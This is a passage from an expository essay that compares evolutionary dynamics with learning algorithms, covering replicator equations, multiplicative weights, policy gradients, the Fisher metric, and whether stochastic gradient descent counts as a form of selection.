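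The paper also examines a different fitness, proposed by Ay and Erb in 2005, which has a Bayesian reading in every game. It multiplies each payoff by the logarithm of the probability of the opponent's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the opponent cooperates two times in three, cooperation scores $3\ln\tfrac{2}{3} = -1.22$ and defection scores $5\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \ln\tfrac{1}{3} = -3.13$, so cooperation spreads. This fitness no longer ranks strategies by what they earn, and the reversal is general. In the Harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant strategy, both players end up defecting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against treating the Bayesian version as the more rational one.

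### Multiplicative weights and sexual reproduction

Computer scientists arrived at nearly the same update by another route. Multiplicative weights is a family of algorithms for choosing repeatedly among options, often called experts. In the version Papadimitriou (2014) presents in a lecture, every expert starts with the same weight. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by $1 + \epsilon G$, where $G$ is the expert's gain at that step and $\epsilon$ is a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With two experts, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and gains of 1 and −1, the weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45. Over many steps the algorithm does about as well as the single best expert, and the shortfall is called regret.

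*Making the most of potential* points out that when $\epsilon$ is very large, the 1 in $1 + \epsilon G$ is negligible and the update becomes the discrete replicator equation. Another version of the algorithm multiplies each weight by $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this factor is the likelihood and the algorithm is Bayes' rule. Shalizi noted that all but one of his main theorems would carry over to other losses, provided the average loss converges.

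*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) applies the algorithm to sexual reproduction. The simple replicator equation doesn't cover this case because sexual reproduction breaks up the parents' gene combinations. The paper models evolution as a game in which each gene is a player, its alleles (alternative versions of the gene) are its strategies, and an allele's frequency is the probability that the gene plays it. All the players receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the organism their alleles produce.

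*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012), the preprint of this work, lists the assumptions. The population is infinite and mates at random, and its generations do not overlap. Each organism carries one copy of each gene, and offspring inherit different genes independently. There is no mutation. Selection is weak, meaning that the fitness of every combination of alleles lies between $1 - s$ and $1 + s$ for some small $s$. The proof also treats the alleles of different genes as statistically independent, so a combination's frequency is the product of its alleles' frequencies.

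Under these assumptions, an allele's average fitness over its possible partners is $1 + s \times \text{payoff}$, and its share grows by that factor divided by the population mean. This is multiplicative weights with $\epsilon = s$. Here is an example with two genes, two alleles each and $s = 0.03$:

| | $b_1$ (share 0.2) | $b_2$ (share 0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (share 0.2) | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.980 |
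| $a_2$ (share 0.8) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

The population mean is 0.9928, so the share of $a_1$ falls from 0.2 to 0.197. Although $a_1$ belongs to the fittest combination, it is usually paired with $b_2$, and that combination does badly. The share of $b_1$ falls too, and as each becomes rarer the other does worse. The population ends up consisting of $a_2b_2$ organisms with a fitness of 1.00. Without sex, $a_1b_1$ organisms would breed true and take over. Chastain and colleagues say that sex favours alleles with high "mixability", meaning alleles that do well with a wide range of partners.

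The learner in this model is the gene, meaning a position in the genome where alleles compete. The alleles, which are Dawkins's replicators, are only its options, and the organisms store their frequencies. The unit of selection could therefore be something other than the learner.

Meir and Parkes (2015) showed in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* that selection itself makes the alleles of different genes statistically dependent. In their numerical example, the alleles start out independent, but after one generation the first combination of alleles has a frequency of 0.094, when independence would give 0.088. So the theorem can't be applied generation after generation, which the claim that evolution *is* multiplicative weights requires. They repaired this with a version of the algorithm in which each player takes account of the correlations. This version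 gives the next generation's allele frequencies exactly, for any strength of selection and any rate of recombination, but it doesn't determine how the alleles are combined.

Their other objection is to Chastain and colleagues' use of the regret guarantee to describe a quantity that each gene maximises. Under weak selection, the population settles into a state where no gene could do better by switching alleles, and a player in such a state has no regret by definition. The guarantee therefore shows only that the process converges, and the result can be as poor as the worst local maximum, like $a_2b_2$ in the example. When Meir and Parkes simulated random fitness tables with eight alleles of one gene and five of another, most runs did not reach the fittest combination. They report that Chastain and colleagues disagreed with their conclusions.

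*Game changing mutation* (Edhan and Hellman, 2025) adds the missing mutations by treating a new allele as a new move in the game. If $a_2b_2$ is still the best reply to itself in the enlarged game, the population stays at $a_2b_2$. Otherwise it moves to another equilibrium with higher fitness.

### Cross learning

In each of these cases, a whole population or list of hypotheses corresponds to one learner. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997), the economists Börgers and Sarin derived this correspondence for a learner that merely repeats rewarded actions. They used Cross learning, a form of a 1950s learning model by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller.

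The learner chooses action $i$ with probability $p_i$ and receives a payoff $u_i$ between 0 and 1. It then moves the probability of the chosen action towards one by a fraction $\theta u_i$ of the remaining distance, and shrinks all the other probabilities by the same fraction. Action $i$ therefore gains $\theta u_i(1 - p_i)$ if chosen and loses $\theta u_j p_i$ if the learner chooses some other action $j$. The average change is

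$$p_i\,\theta u_i(1-p_i) - \sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,\theta u_j\,p_i = \theta\,p_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average payoff. Divided by $\theta$, this is the replicator equation in continuous time, $\dot p_i = p_i(u_i - \bar u)$, with payoff as fitness. The learner never works out $\bar u$. The term appears because every reward for one action takes probability from the others.

Suppose that an animal presses two levers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that the levers give rewards of 0 and 1, and that $\theta = 0.1$. If it presses the first lever, nothing changes. If it presses the second, the probability of pressing that lever again rises to 0.19. The expected probability after one press is therefore 0.109, an average increase of 0.09 per unit of $\theta$. Börgers and Sarin showed that as the steps become smaller and more frequent, the learner's path converges to the smooth replicator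 path. In their working paper, they attached conditions to this result and found that the replicator process still matters when those conditions fail.

The limit matters because a learner with $\theta$ above zero can settle on the worse lever. If the payoffs are instead 0.5 and 1, even the worse lever reinforces itself. The replicator equation takes the better lever's probability to one. But with $\theta = 0.1$, each press of the worse lever cuts the better one's probability by 5 per cent, and about 13 per cent of learners never press the better lever at all. With $\theta = 0.01$, about one learner in a billion never presses it. Similarly, small populations differ from the replicator equation because a good variant can disappear by chance before it spreads.

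### Policy gradients and the Fisher metric

Modern reinforcement learning usually stores a policy as a network's parameters and improves it by gradient ascent on the expected reward. In the simplest case there is one parameter $z_i$ for each action, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If action $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward is $\bar r$, the gradient of $\bar r$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. This looks like the replicator equation, but it gives the speed of the parameter and not of the probability. The probability moves at

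$$\dot p_i = p_i\Big(\dot z_i - \sum_j p_j \dot z_j\Big).$$

With the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.1, so plain gradient ascent changes the parameters at rates of −0.09 and 0.09. The second action's probability therefore rises at a rate of $0.1 \times (0.09 + 0.072) = 0.0162$. Replicator dynamics would raise it at $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.09$, more than five times as fast. Replicator dynamics has a larger relative advantage when the rewarded action is rarer. If that action starts at a probability of 0.001, replicator dynamics takes 6.9 units of time to bring it to one half, and plain gradient ascent takes about 506.

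The natural gradient removes the discrepancy by measuring the length of a step by how much the probability distribution changes, not by how much the parameters change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) includes a short proof that natural gradient ascent on softmax parameters is the replicator equation, and calls the plain version a "warped" form of it. Both the natural and plain gradients end up on the best actions. If two actions are equally good, replicator dynamics preserves the ratio between their probabilities, whereas the plain gradient increases the probability of the likelier one proportionally faster.

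So the two methods pursue the same objective and differ only in how they measure distance. The natural gradient uses the Fisher metric, in which a small change $\Delta p$ has squared length

$$\sum_i \frac{(\Delta p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

This distance reflects how easily one could use data to distinguish the old distribution from the new one. Raising an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 has about 2.8 times the squared length of raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. When distance is measured in the softmax parameters, the ratio is 7.7, which is why the plain gradient is so slow to increase the probability of rare actions.

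The replicator equation gives the step that maximises the gain $\sum r_i \Delta p_i$ minus half the step's squared length in the Fisher metric, subject to the changes summing to zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $r_i - \Delta p_i/p_i = \lambda$ for some constant $\lambda$, so $\Delta p_i = p_i(r_i - \lambda)$. The changes sum to zero only if $\lambda = \bar r$, so $\Delta p_i = p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. Frank used the same trade-off between gain and distance to explain why a matrix times a gradient is so common.

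Population geneticists already knew this way of measuring distance as the Shahshahani metric, after Siavash Shahshahani, who introduced it in 1979. In matrix form, replicator dynamics is $\dot{\mathbf p} = \mathbf F \mathbf r$, where $\mathbf F$ has entries $p_i(1 - p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. $\mathbf F$ is the covariance matrix of membership in each variant, so $\mathbf F\mathbf r$ is the selection term of the Price equation with "being of type $i$" as the trait. The plain gradient gives $\dot{\mathbf p} = \mathbf F^2 \mathbf r$, which applies the covariance matrix twice. Unlike the learning rate in SGD, $\mathbf F$ is the covariance of an actual distribution, the policy's distribution over its actions.

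*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) proves the gradient property for traits that vary continuously. Edhan and Hellman proved it for sexual populations, with a separate metric for each gene. But the property requires an objective for the population to climb. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the average payoff within a population is always zero, and the strategies' shares cycle without climbing any objective.

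The metric comes from the mathematics of probability distributions and needs no biological assumptions, so Harper concluded that results such as Fisher's theorem on the rate of increase in fitness are mathematical facts that happen to model evolution. Likewise, the match with the policy gradient shows that one equation suits both subjects, but it gives no reason to think that a policy's actions reproduce.

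### Policies with shared parameters

The exact match requires a separate parameter for each action. In a neural network, each parameter affects many outputs, so the probabilities can't all change as they would under replicator dynamics. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) shows that the natural gradient is then the best available least-squares approximation to replicator dynamics.

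Suppose that a single parameter $\theta$ sets the softmax logits of three actions to 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and that $\theta = 0$, so each action has probability 1/3. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1. Relative to the average reward, the actions score −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so replicator dynamics would raise the probabilities of the second and third at a rate of 1/9 each. But a small increase in $\theta$ only moves probability from the first action to the third. The natural gradient fits a straight line to the three scores, which gives −1/2, 0 and 1/2. The third action's probability therefore rises at a rate of 1/6, while the second's does not change, although both actions have the same reward.

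Engineers rarely use even this approximation for large networks, because the Fisher matrix, like the Hessian in Newton's method, is too large to work with. They mostly train these networks with Adam or plain gradient descent.

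## The view that evolution and learning are one process

Some researchers conclude from the shared equations that evolution and learning are a single process, which biologists have studied in populations and psychologists and engineers in learners. The idea is older than the Price equation. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every gain in knowledge, from a species' adaptations to a scientist's insight, needs a source of blind variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way of preserving the successful ones. He held that when an animal seems to go straight to the right answer, as when a deer sees a cliff and turns away, it is relying on the results of earlier blind trials, in this case the ones through which natural selection produced eyes.

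The psychologist B. F. Skinner made a similar claim in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), arguing that natural selection shapes species, rewards shape individual behavior, and the success or failure of groups shapes their customs. He thought this kind of causation occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make. The result for Cross learning supports his claim about individuals, but that result doesn't extend to SGD, which has no competing actions whose shares could change.

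Campbell and Skinner argued that learning is a kind of selection. More recent work mostly argues that evolution is a kind of learning.

### Gene networks that learn

*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) combines evolutionary theory with learning theory. Evolutionary theory explains how random variation and selection produce small improvements that add up. Learning theory explains how small improvements, such as those that follow reward and punishment, let a system use past experience to act well later. If natural selection supplies such improvements, evolution should be able to learn from experience too. According to the University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), Watson thinks this could better explain how natural selection produces designs that look intelligent.

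In the models behind this argument, the learner is a gene-regulatory network, the set of genes that raise or lower one another's activity as an embryo develops. Each influence has a numerical strength, like a weight in a neural network, which mutations change. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they are active together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), by Watson and co-authors, argues that regulatory connections evolve in the same way.

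A sketch with two genes shows why. Suppose that natural selection favours the activity levels $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the adult, each either +1 (high) or −1 (low). Gene 1's adult activity is

$$P_1 = g_1 + b\,g_2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the levels in the embryo and $b$ is the influence of gene 2 on gene 1. Fitness rises with the match $s_1P_1$, so a mutation that changes $b$ by $\Delta b$ changes the match by $s_1g_2\Delta b$. Selection also acts on $g_2$, which soon takes the same sign as $s_2$. The mutation then helps if $\Delta b$ has the same sign as $s_1s_2$. The connection therefore becomes more positive when selection favours both genes high or both low, and more negative when it favours one high and the other low.

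If selection favours the two genes together in two environments out of three, the connection ends up positive. The genes then tend to rise and fall together even after selection stops, so the network retains a trace of its ancestors' environments. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* summarises this with the slogan "genes that are selected together wire together".

### A simulation of evolution that overfits

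*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) argues that evolution could prepare organisms for environments that none of their ancestors met, even though natural selection has no foresight. Neural networks have no foresight either, but they handle new examples well when these share regularities with the ones they were trained on, and evolution could do the same with new environments.

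They tested this on simulated creatures resembling insects, with four body parts such as antennae and front wings. Four traits controlled each part. One setting of the four produced the part, the opposite setting removed it, and anything in between was useless. Evolution was supposed to discover a class of eight body plans, but the simulated environments favoured only three of them. The target rotated among these three, changing after a fixed number of generations. In each generation the program mutated the genotype and kept the mutant if it was fitter. Mutations to the regulatory connections were much smaller than mutations to the embryo's starting levels.

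To find out what the connections had learned, Kouvaris and colleagues turned selection off. They gave the evolved network 5,000 random embryos and counted which adults developed. The result depended on how often the environment had changed:

| Generations between changes | What the evolved network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body plan that matched none of the three |
| 40,000 | All three favoured plans and, less often, three new ones |
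| 2,000,000 | Only the first two favoured plans |
| 4,000,000 | Only the first favoured plan |

The time spent in each environment works like a learning rate. If it is too long, the network gets stuck on whatever came first, and if it is too short, the network learns only the average. No interval produced all eight plans. When the environment changed every 20,000 generations, the match to the whole class improved at first and then worsened, while the match to the three favoured plans kept improving. Engineers call this overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

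Engineers reduce overfitting by adding noise to the training data or by penalising large weights, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried the equivalents in evolution. Random noise in the target and a fitness penalty proportional to the square of each connection's strength both helped a little. A penalty proportional to the strength itself, which pushes weak connections all the way to zero, worked best. The network then produced all eight plans, including one it had not produced under any other condition, and its descendants adapted to new targets faster. The penalty had to be moderate, since it worked with a coefficient of 0.22 but the network learned nothing with a coefficient of 0.4.

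This worked because the four traits of a body part vary together in every environment, so selection keeps reinforcing the connections between them. Connections between different parts reflect only which three plans happened to come up, so they stay weak and the cost removes them.

Kouvaris and colleagues conclude that evolving and learning systems are different instances of "the same algorithmic principles", because machine learning's remedies for overfitting also worked in their simulation of evolution. The simulation shows that blind mutation and selection can overfit, and can generalise under the right conditions. But it represented the population as a single genotype, which the program replaced whenever a mutant did better. The researchers justify this by assuming that mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. That assumption makes evolution look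 like training a single network by trial and error, so the model builds in some of the resemblance. They also chose environments with regularities to find. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability addresses how much evolution can learn in general, and treats evolution as a restricted form of learning from examples.

### Individuals as mini-batches

Each SGD step uses a random sample called a mini-batch, and the noise this introduces affects which solution SGD finds. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, found a similar effect in populations whose members live in different surroundings, as when antibodies meet different parts of a virus. In their model the environment as a whole never changes. In each generation every individual draws one microenvironment at random and reproduces according to its fitness there.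 Its offspring, which may mutate, then draw their own microenvironments.

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can do well on average in training and still fail on new data. Suppose it is trained on two sources whose average feature values are (2, 5, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 0), and later faces a third with (2, 0, 0, 5). A classifier that relies equally on the two middle features scores about 3.5 on each of the first two sources and zero on the third. One that uses only the first feature scores 2 on all three, but the first classifier looks better on the pooled training data. A genotype can likewise have a high average fitness but fail badly in some environments, while a generalist does moderately well in all of them.

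Ferretti and colleagues showed that variable fitness makes a population behave as if it were smaller, and so more subject to chance. When selection is strong and mutation weak, its effective size is approximately

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \bar V/\bar f^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the population's average fitness and $\bar V$ is the average variance of a genotype's fitness across microenvironments. If the variance is a quarter of the squared average, a population of 128 fluctuates like one of about 102. When specialists dominate, these fluctuations are larger and tend to carry the population away from its current state. When generalists dominate, the fluctuations are smaller and the population stays longer.

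The simulated genotypes had eight sites, four matched to constant features of the environment and four to variable ones. In a population of $N = 128$, generalists were clearly more common and average fitness was lower than in a control population whose members all experienced the average environment. The correction expected from the equations is about one part in $N$, less than 1 per cent here, but the actual shift was much larger. Populations also favoured genotypes whose mutants have similar fitness, just as SGD tends to settle where the loss is flat.

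The Price equation and the replicator equation match the average direction of change in evolution and learning, whereas here the noise has a similar effect in both. The match is with a special form of SGD in which each mini-batch comes from a single source. Ordinary mini-batches drawn from pooled data would hide the differences between sources. Ferretti and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't claim that evolution and learning are the same process.

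### Multilevel learning

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, do make that claim. They describe the correspondence as "not a simple analogy" but a sign of deep unity among evolutionary processes. The first of their seven principles is that every evolving system has a loss function, which evolution minimises. They obtain the loss $H$ from the fitness $\varphi$ by

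$$H = -T\log\varphi,$$

where $T$ is a constant that they compare to a temperature. Suppose that $T = 1$ and take fitness to be the number of surviving young. A fast deer with 1.5 young has a loss of −0.405, and a slow deer with one has a loss of zero. Over two generations the fast deer's advantage multiplies to 2.25, while its loss simply doubles to −0.811.

"Toward a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning" models an organism and its environment together as a neural network. The neurons' states represent the current condition of both, and the weights represent what changes more slowly. The loss measures how badly the organism predicts its environment, and the weights change by gradient descent. Which variables count as weights depends on the time scale. When the sugar around a bacterium switches from glucose to galactose, the environment changes within seconds, the cell adjusts its gene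 activity within minutes or hours, and its genome may take many generations to change. Over one lifetime, gene activity changes by learning while the genome stays fixed, but over thousands of generations the genome also changes by learning. The same equations apply at every scale with different learning rates, hence the name "multilevel learning."

In this theory, natural selection develops late. At first, the more stable structures outlast the others, which Vanchurin and colleagues call selection for persistence. Natural selection begins when the slowest variables become digital, like the letters of DNA, so that a system can copy them accurately. Vanchurin and colleagues identify this point with the origin of life. They still describe all evolution as a stochastic learning algorithm and list SGD among the algorithms that implement selection.

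The theory assumes a loss function and gradient descent on the weights, so it can't provide independent evidence that evolution follows gradient descent. The loss function is especially hard to justify when fitness depends on which variants are common, as in rock-paper-scissors, where evolution doesn't minimise any fixed quantity. A loss that changes with the population could be made to fit, but it would do little to predict where the population is going. Vanchurin and colleagues call their work only an outline and say that its testable consequences remain to be worked out.

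Vanchurin has since tried to make the correspondence between evolution and learning more exact. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) treats an organism's genotype as the weights of a network and its phenotype (its observable traits) as the states of the neurons. Vanchurin derives Lande's equation from the Price equation by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and that the population is concentrated enough for fitness to be nearly linear across it. He then assumes a bell-shaped population and measures distance in units of its spread. The covariance matrix is then the inverse of the metric, and Lande's equation becomes gradient ascent on fitness. Frank's law has a similar form, but Vanchurin also asks which learning algorithm evolution uses.

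His answer depends on the random fluctuations in the fitness gradient. Suppose the gradient is 8 in each of two directions, and the variance of its noise is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. SGD does not adjust for the noise, so it moves in proportion to 8 and 8. The natural gradient divides by the variance, which gives 2 and 8, while methods like Adam divide roughly by its square root, which gives 4 and 8. In earlier work Vanchurin conjectured that the square-root rule is important for biological complexity. Biologists have measured the covariance of genotypes but not the noise. To measure the noise, they would have to follow populations for many generations and separate selection from chance.

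Such a measurement could distinguish the candidate algorithms, but it couldn't refute the claim that evolution is learning, because every candidate is a learning algorithm and Vanchurin allows the metric to depend on the noise in ways other than these three.

### Cumulative selection without a population

Arthur defines selection without requiring a population, so his definition covers the SGD used to train networks. He gives three conditions for cumulative selection: the features of a system vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it. He calls the last condition memory. If the system is a population of organisms, the conditions reduce to Lewontin's.

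Arthur's main example, adapted from a model by Dawkins, is a single combination lock that never reproduces. It has 23 wheels of 26 letters. At one random combination per second, finding a particular 23-letter phrase takes about $10^{25}$ years. But if each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the letters have to come in order, and less than two minutes when they can come in any order. States with more correct letters also last longer, since the chance that a spin fixes at least one letter is 54 per cent with 20 letters wrong but only 7.5 per cent with two wrong. Arthur concludes that small random changes can produce a complex adaptation in a reasonable time without a population.

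In SGD, the network is the system and its parameters are the features. The random choice of training examples supplies the variation, the small gradients near good parameter values make good states last, and a small learning rate provides the memory.

One difficulty is that SGD slows down wherever the gradient is small, which can happen even when the network performs poorly. Vanchurin and colleagues point out that learning systems often stall near saddle points, where few moves reduce the loss. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer, so the parameters of a stalled network would count as adaptations too.

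Arthur responds to the objection that gradient steps aren't blind. He thinks including biased forms of search does "little harm", and he compares SGD to selective breeding, where the breeder controls how the offspring vary but Lewontin's conditions still hold. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, and their mutations are as blind as those of wild animals. Editing genes directly would be a closer parallel to SGD, since the gradient determines the change.

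Read literally, the first condition also admits SGD but excludes gradient descent that uses all the training data at once, because its parameters don't vary randomly. This is an odd distinction, since both methods improve the parameters by following the gradient. Campbell's answer about shortcuts suggests another defence, that people discovered gradient descent through earlier trials. But then the blind variation and selection happened among methods of calculation, not among the parameters of the network being trained.

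### Is the definition too wide?

Saying that SGD is selection would be uninformative if every change counted as selection. Arthur accepts this and lists processes that his conditions exclude. The genes of an individual fruit fly don't vary during its life, neutral variants in a population don't differ in persistence, and random search has no memory. He also excludes sieves, because they produce no new variation. If someone pours gravel through finer and finer meshes, only the smallest stones reach the bottom. Granite weathers into quartz sand in the same way, since the other minerals dissolve and the quartz remains.

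The examples show that the definition has limits, but advocates of a broad concept of selection draw those limits in different places. Price's example of the fossil teeth is a sieve, which he counted as selection and Arthur doesn't. The quartz would probably also count as selection for persistence in the theory of Vanchurin and colleagues, but they reserve "natural selection" for systems that copy stored information, which is closer to the definitions that require reproduction. On their usage, SGD would be selection but not natural selection.

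Arthur's three conditions also seem to cover cases such as a marble in a shaken egg tray. The marble moves randomly, stays longer in the hollows than on the ridges, and is usually close to where it was a moment ago, but few people would say that anything had selected its position. Arthur could reply that his concept is useful mainly where it explains how something very unlikely arose quickly from random variation, as with the lock. In SGD, however, the gradient already explains most of the speed, so it is unclear what the idea of selection adds.

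### What the view implies about units

Vanchurin and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion about units of selection. They hold that these units exist at every level from genes to the biosphere, and that no level is inherently preferred. Levels can conflict, as when a cell would do best by dividing quickly but the body does better by restraining it. They see a similar conflict in neural networks, where a state that suits one neuron's task can be bad for the network's. Neurons, groups of neurons and whole networks would then all be candidate units of selection.

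But they also say that selection at a given level requires units that differ from one another and compete. If every population of a species were internally uniform and isolated from its rivals, selection among populations could not occur. A network trained alone by SGD has no rival networks, so the whole network doesn't meet this requirement. Whether its neurons do depends on whether they compete for anything, which the theory alone doesn't determine.

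In the simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues, the program selected whole genotypes, but they described the learning as taking place in the regulatory connections. So even if evolution is a form of learning, selection may act on something other than what learns.

Arthur deliberately infers nothing about units. He considers it an advantage that researchers can choose a "focal unit" and avoid arguments about populations and reproduction. His example is the equal ratio of males to females. The usual explanation is that parents who produce the scarcer sex have more grandchildren. Arthur adds that a population with a lopsided ratio changes sooner than one with an even ratio, so the even ratio persists. Both explanations are correct, although the first is about parents and the second is about the population. For SGD, he chose the whole network as the system. Someone else could apply the same conditions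 to one layer or a single parameter, so the conditions can't show which part of a network an adaptation belongs to.

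## The view that gradient descent is a limiting case of selection

Arthur treated SGD as a form of selection by widening the definition of selection. Other results assume ordinary random mutation and competition between variants, and show that as the mutations become very small, the variants change on average as they would under gradient descent.

The simplest case is an organism whose genome is a single number. It leaves two offspring, one a perfect copy and the other a mutant whose number is 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower, with equal chances. Let the logarithm of fitness, here called the score, rise by 2 for every unit of the genome. The mutant's score then differs from the copy's by $d = +0.2$ or $d = -0.2$. One of the two becomes the only parent of the next generation, and the mutant's chance of winning is the logistic function

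$$S(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

This is the chance it would have if the winner came from a draw in which each variant's odds were proportional to its fitness.

The better mutant wins 55 per cent of the time and the worse one 45 per cent, so the genome rises by 0.1 in 27.5 per cent of generations, falls by 0.1 in 22.5 per cent, and otherwise doesn't change. The average change is $0.1 \times (0.275 - 0.225) = 0.005$. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.0025 gives the same step, since the gradient is 2 and $0.0025 \times 2 = 0.005$. For a mutation of size $m$, the matching learning rate is $m^2/4$. The factor of 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function when the competitors are equally fit. The mutation size is squared because a larger mutation both moves the genome further and makes the odds of winning more uneven.

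The formula is an approximation that improves as mutations shrink:

| Mutation size | True average step | Slope × $m^2/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00498 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 4.5 |

Only the average movement behaves like gradient ascent. In any one generation, the typical random movement is about 0.07, fourteen times the average step. After 200 generations the genome has risen by 1 on average, but separate lines of descent vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1. Smaller mutations don't reduce this scatter. With mutations of 0.01, the same rise takes 20,000 generations and ends with the same scatter. Getting close to noise-free gradient ascent requires averaging over many lines or making the better variant win more reliably.

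### Genomes with many numbers

With more than one gene, the result must also give the direction of the average step. Suppose the score rises by 2 per unit of the first gene and doesn't depend on the second. A mutation that raises both genes by 0.1 has the same chance of winning as one that raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. If both mutations are equally common, their effects on the second gene cancel on average, leaving only the rise in the first.

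The same argument works for any gradient, because one can rotate the axes until the gradient lies along one of them. The argument requires mutations to be equally likely in every direction and small enough that the change in score depends only on the slope. Each mutation then has a mirror image on the other side of the gradient with the same chance of being selected, so the sideways parts cancel on average. The average change points straight up the gradient, because a mutation with an uphill component is selected more often than its opposite.

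The contest doesn't have to follow the logistic function, as long as a fitter mutant never has a lower chance of winning than a less fit one. But the function affects the step length. If the fitter variant always won, the organism with one gene would move by 0.05 on average whether the slope was 2 or 200. The learning rate is constant only if the chance of winning changes smoothly around a tie, as it does with the logistic function.

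### Dropping the assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, none of which is wholly true of real organisms: fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way, genomes are fixed-length lists of continuous numbers, mutations are equally likely in every direction, mutations are tiny, only one parent and its offspring exist at a time, and genomes never mix.

Fitness isn't fixed when it depends on how common each variant is, as it did for the two colour forms hunted by predators. Each generation may still follow the current slope, but the slope changes as the population does. This is more like self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, than ordinary SGD.

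DNA is a string of letters, so strictly speaking its fitness has no gradient. One can still compare a sequence's fitness with that of sequences that differ by one letter, which gives a list of differences in place of a gradient.

If mutations are larger in some directions than in others, the average step is still uphill but no longer in the direction of the gradient. With mutations of ±0.1 in one gene and ±0.2 in another, and a slope of 2 in both, the average steps are 0.005 and 0.02. The covariance matrix in Lande's equation has the same effect. Biased mutations are a bigger departure from gradient descent, because they move the genome even without selection. If mutations averaged +0.01 instead of zero, about half would still win, and the genome would drift by an average of +0.005 per generation.

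Larger mutations make the step depend on the curvature of the fitness landscape as well as its slope. They can also cross a dip in fitness that gradient ascent would never enter.

A large population behaves like a single parent if, as Kouvaris and colleagues assumed, mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next appears. The probability that a new mutation takes over the population then replaces the logistic function. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review of work on adaptation, reports that natural populations often violate this assumption. For example, beneficial mutations in different asexual lineages may compete, so that one eliminates another, a process called clonal interference. The review also reports that population size matters even when mutations are rare. In a study by Servajean and Bitbol, the first fitness peak that populations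 reached from a random genotype was often highest, on average, at an intermediate population size rather than in the limit of very large populations.

Sex restores the result in one respect. If genomes mix freely, two beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals can end up in the same descendant, so each can spread or disappear separately. The total change over a period is then a sum of steps that each follow the gradient on average. This requires a population that never splits into species and mutations with effects too small to change one another's value. An allele that does well only alongside certain other alleles, like $a_1$ in the two-gene example, violates the second requirement.

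### Mutation noise and data noise

Even when all the assumptions hold, the result is gradient ascent with noise, which isn't quite what engineers mean by SGD. In SGD the noise comes from sampling the data, so it carries information about the data. Suppose half of the training examples push two parameters up together, and the other half push both down by the same amount. The gradient over all the data is zero, but SGD still moves the two parameters, always both up or both down. Under mutation and selection on average fitness, a mutant with one parameter raised and the other lowered is as likely to win as any other mutant, so the two parameters wander independently.

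The model comes closer to SGD if each generation lives in a randomly chosen environment, which corresponds to SGD's random sample of data. The two parameters then tend to move together, but only slightly. If each environment has a slope of plus or minus 1 in both parameters, a mutation size of 0.1 gives an average shared movement of 0.0025, compared with random movements of about 0.07. As mutations get smaller, their randomness hides the environment's randomness more completely.

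A defender of the equivalence can reply that Adam and many other training methods also differ from plain SGD, in step length and in other ways, so mutation and selection belong to the same broad family of noisy gradient methods. This is a fair point, but it is a weaker claim than equivalence with SGD. The differences within the family matter to engineers, who often choose Adam because it trains faster, and we would need separate arguments to apply SGD-specific findings to evolution.

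It is also unclear how much the theorem explains. If a procedure only compares fitness at nearby points and treats all directions alike, nothing except the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step has to lie along it. Selection makes the step go up rather than down. The result is therefore robust, but it would also hold for many search procedures that nobody would call evolution.

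### One network, mutated and tested

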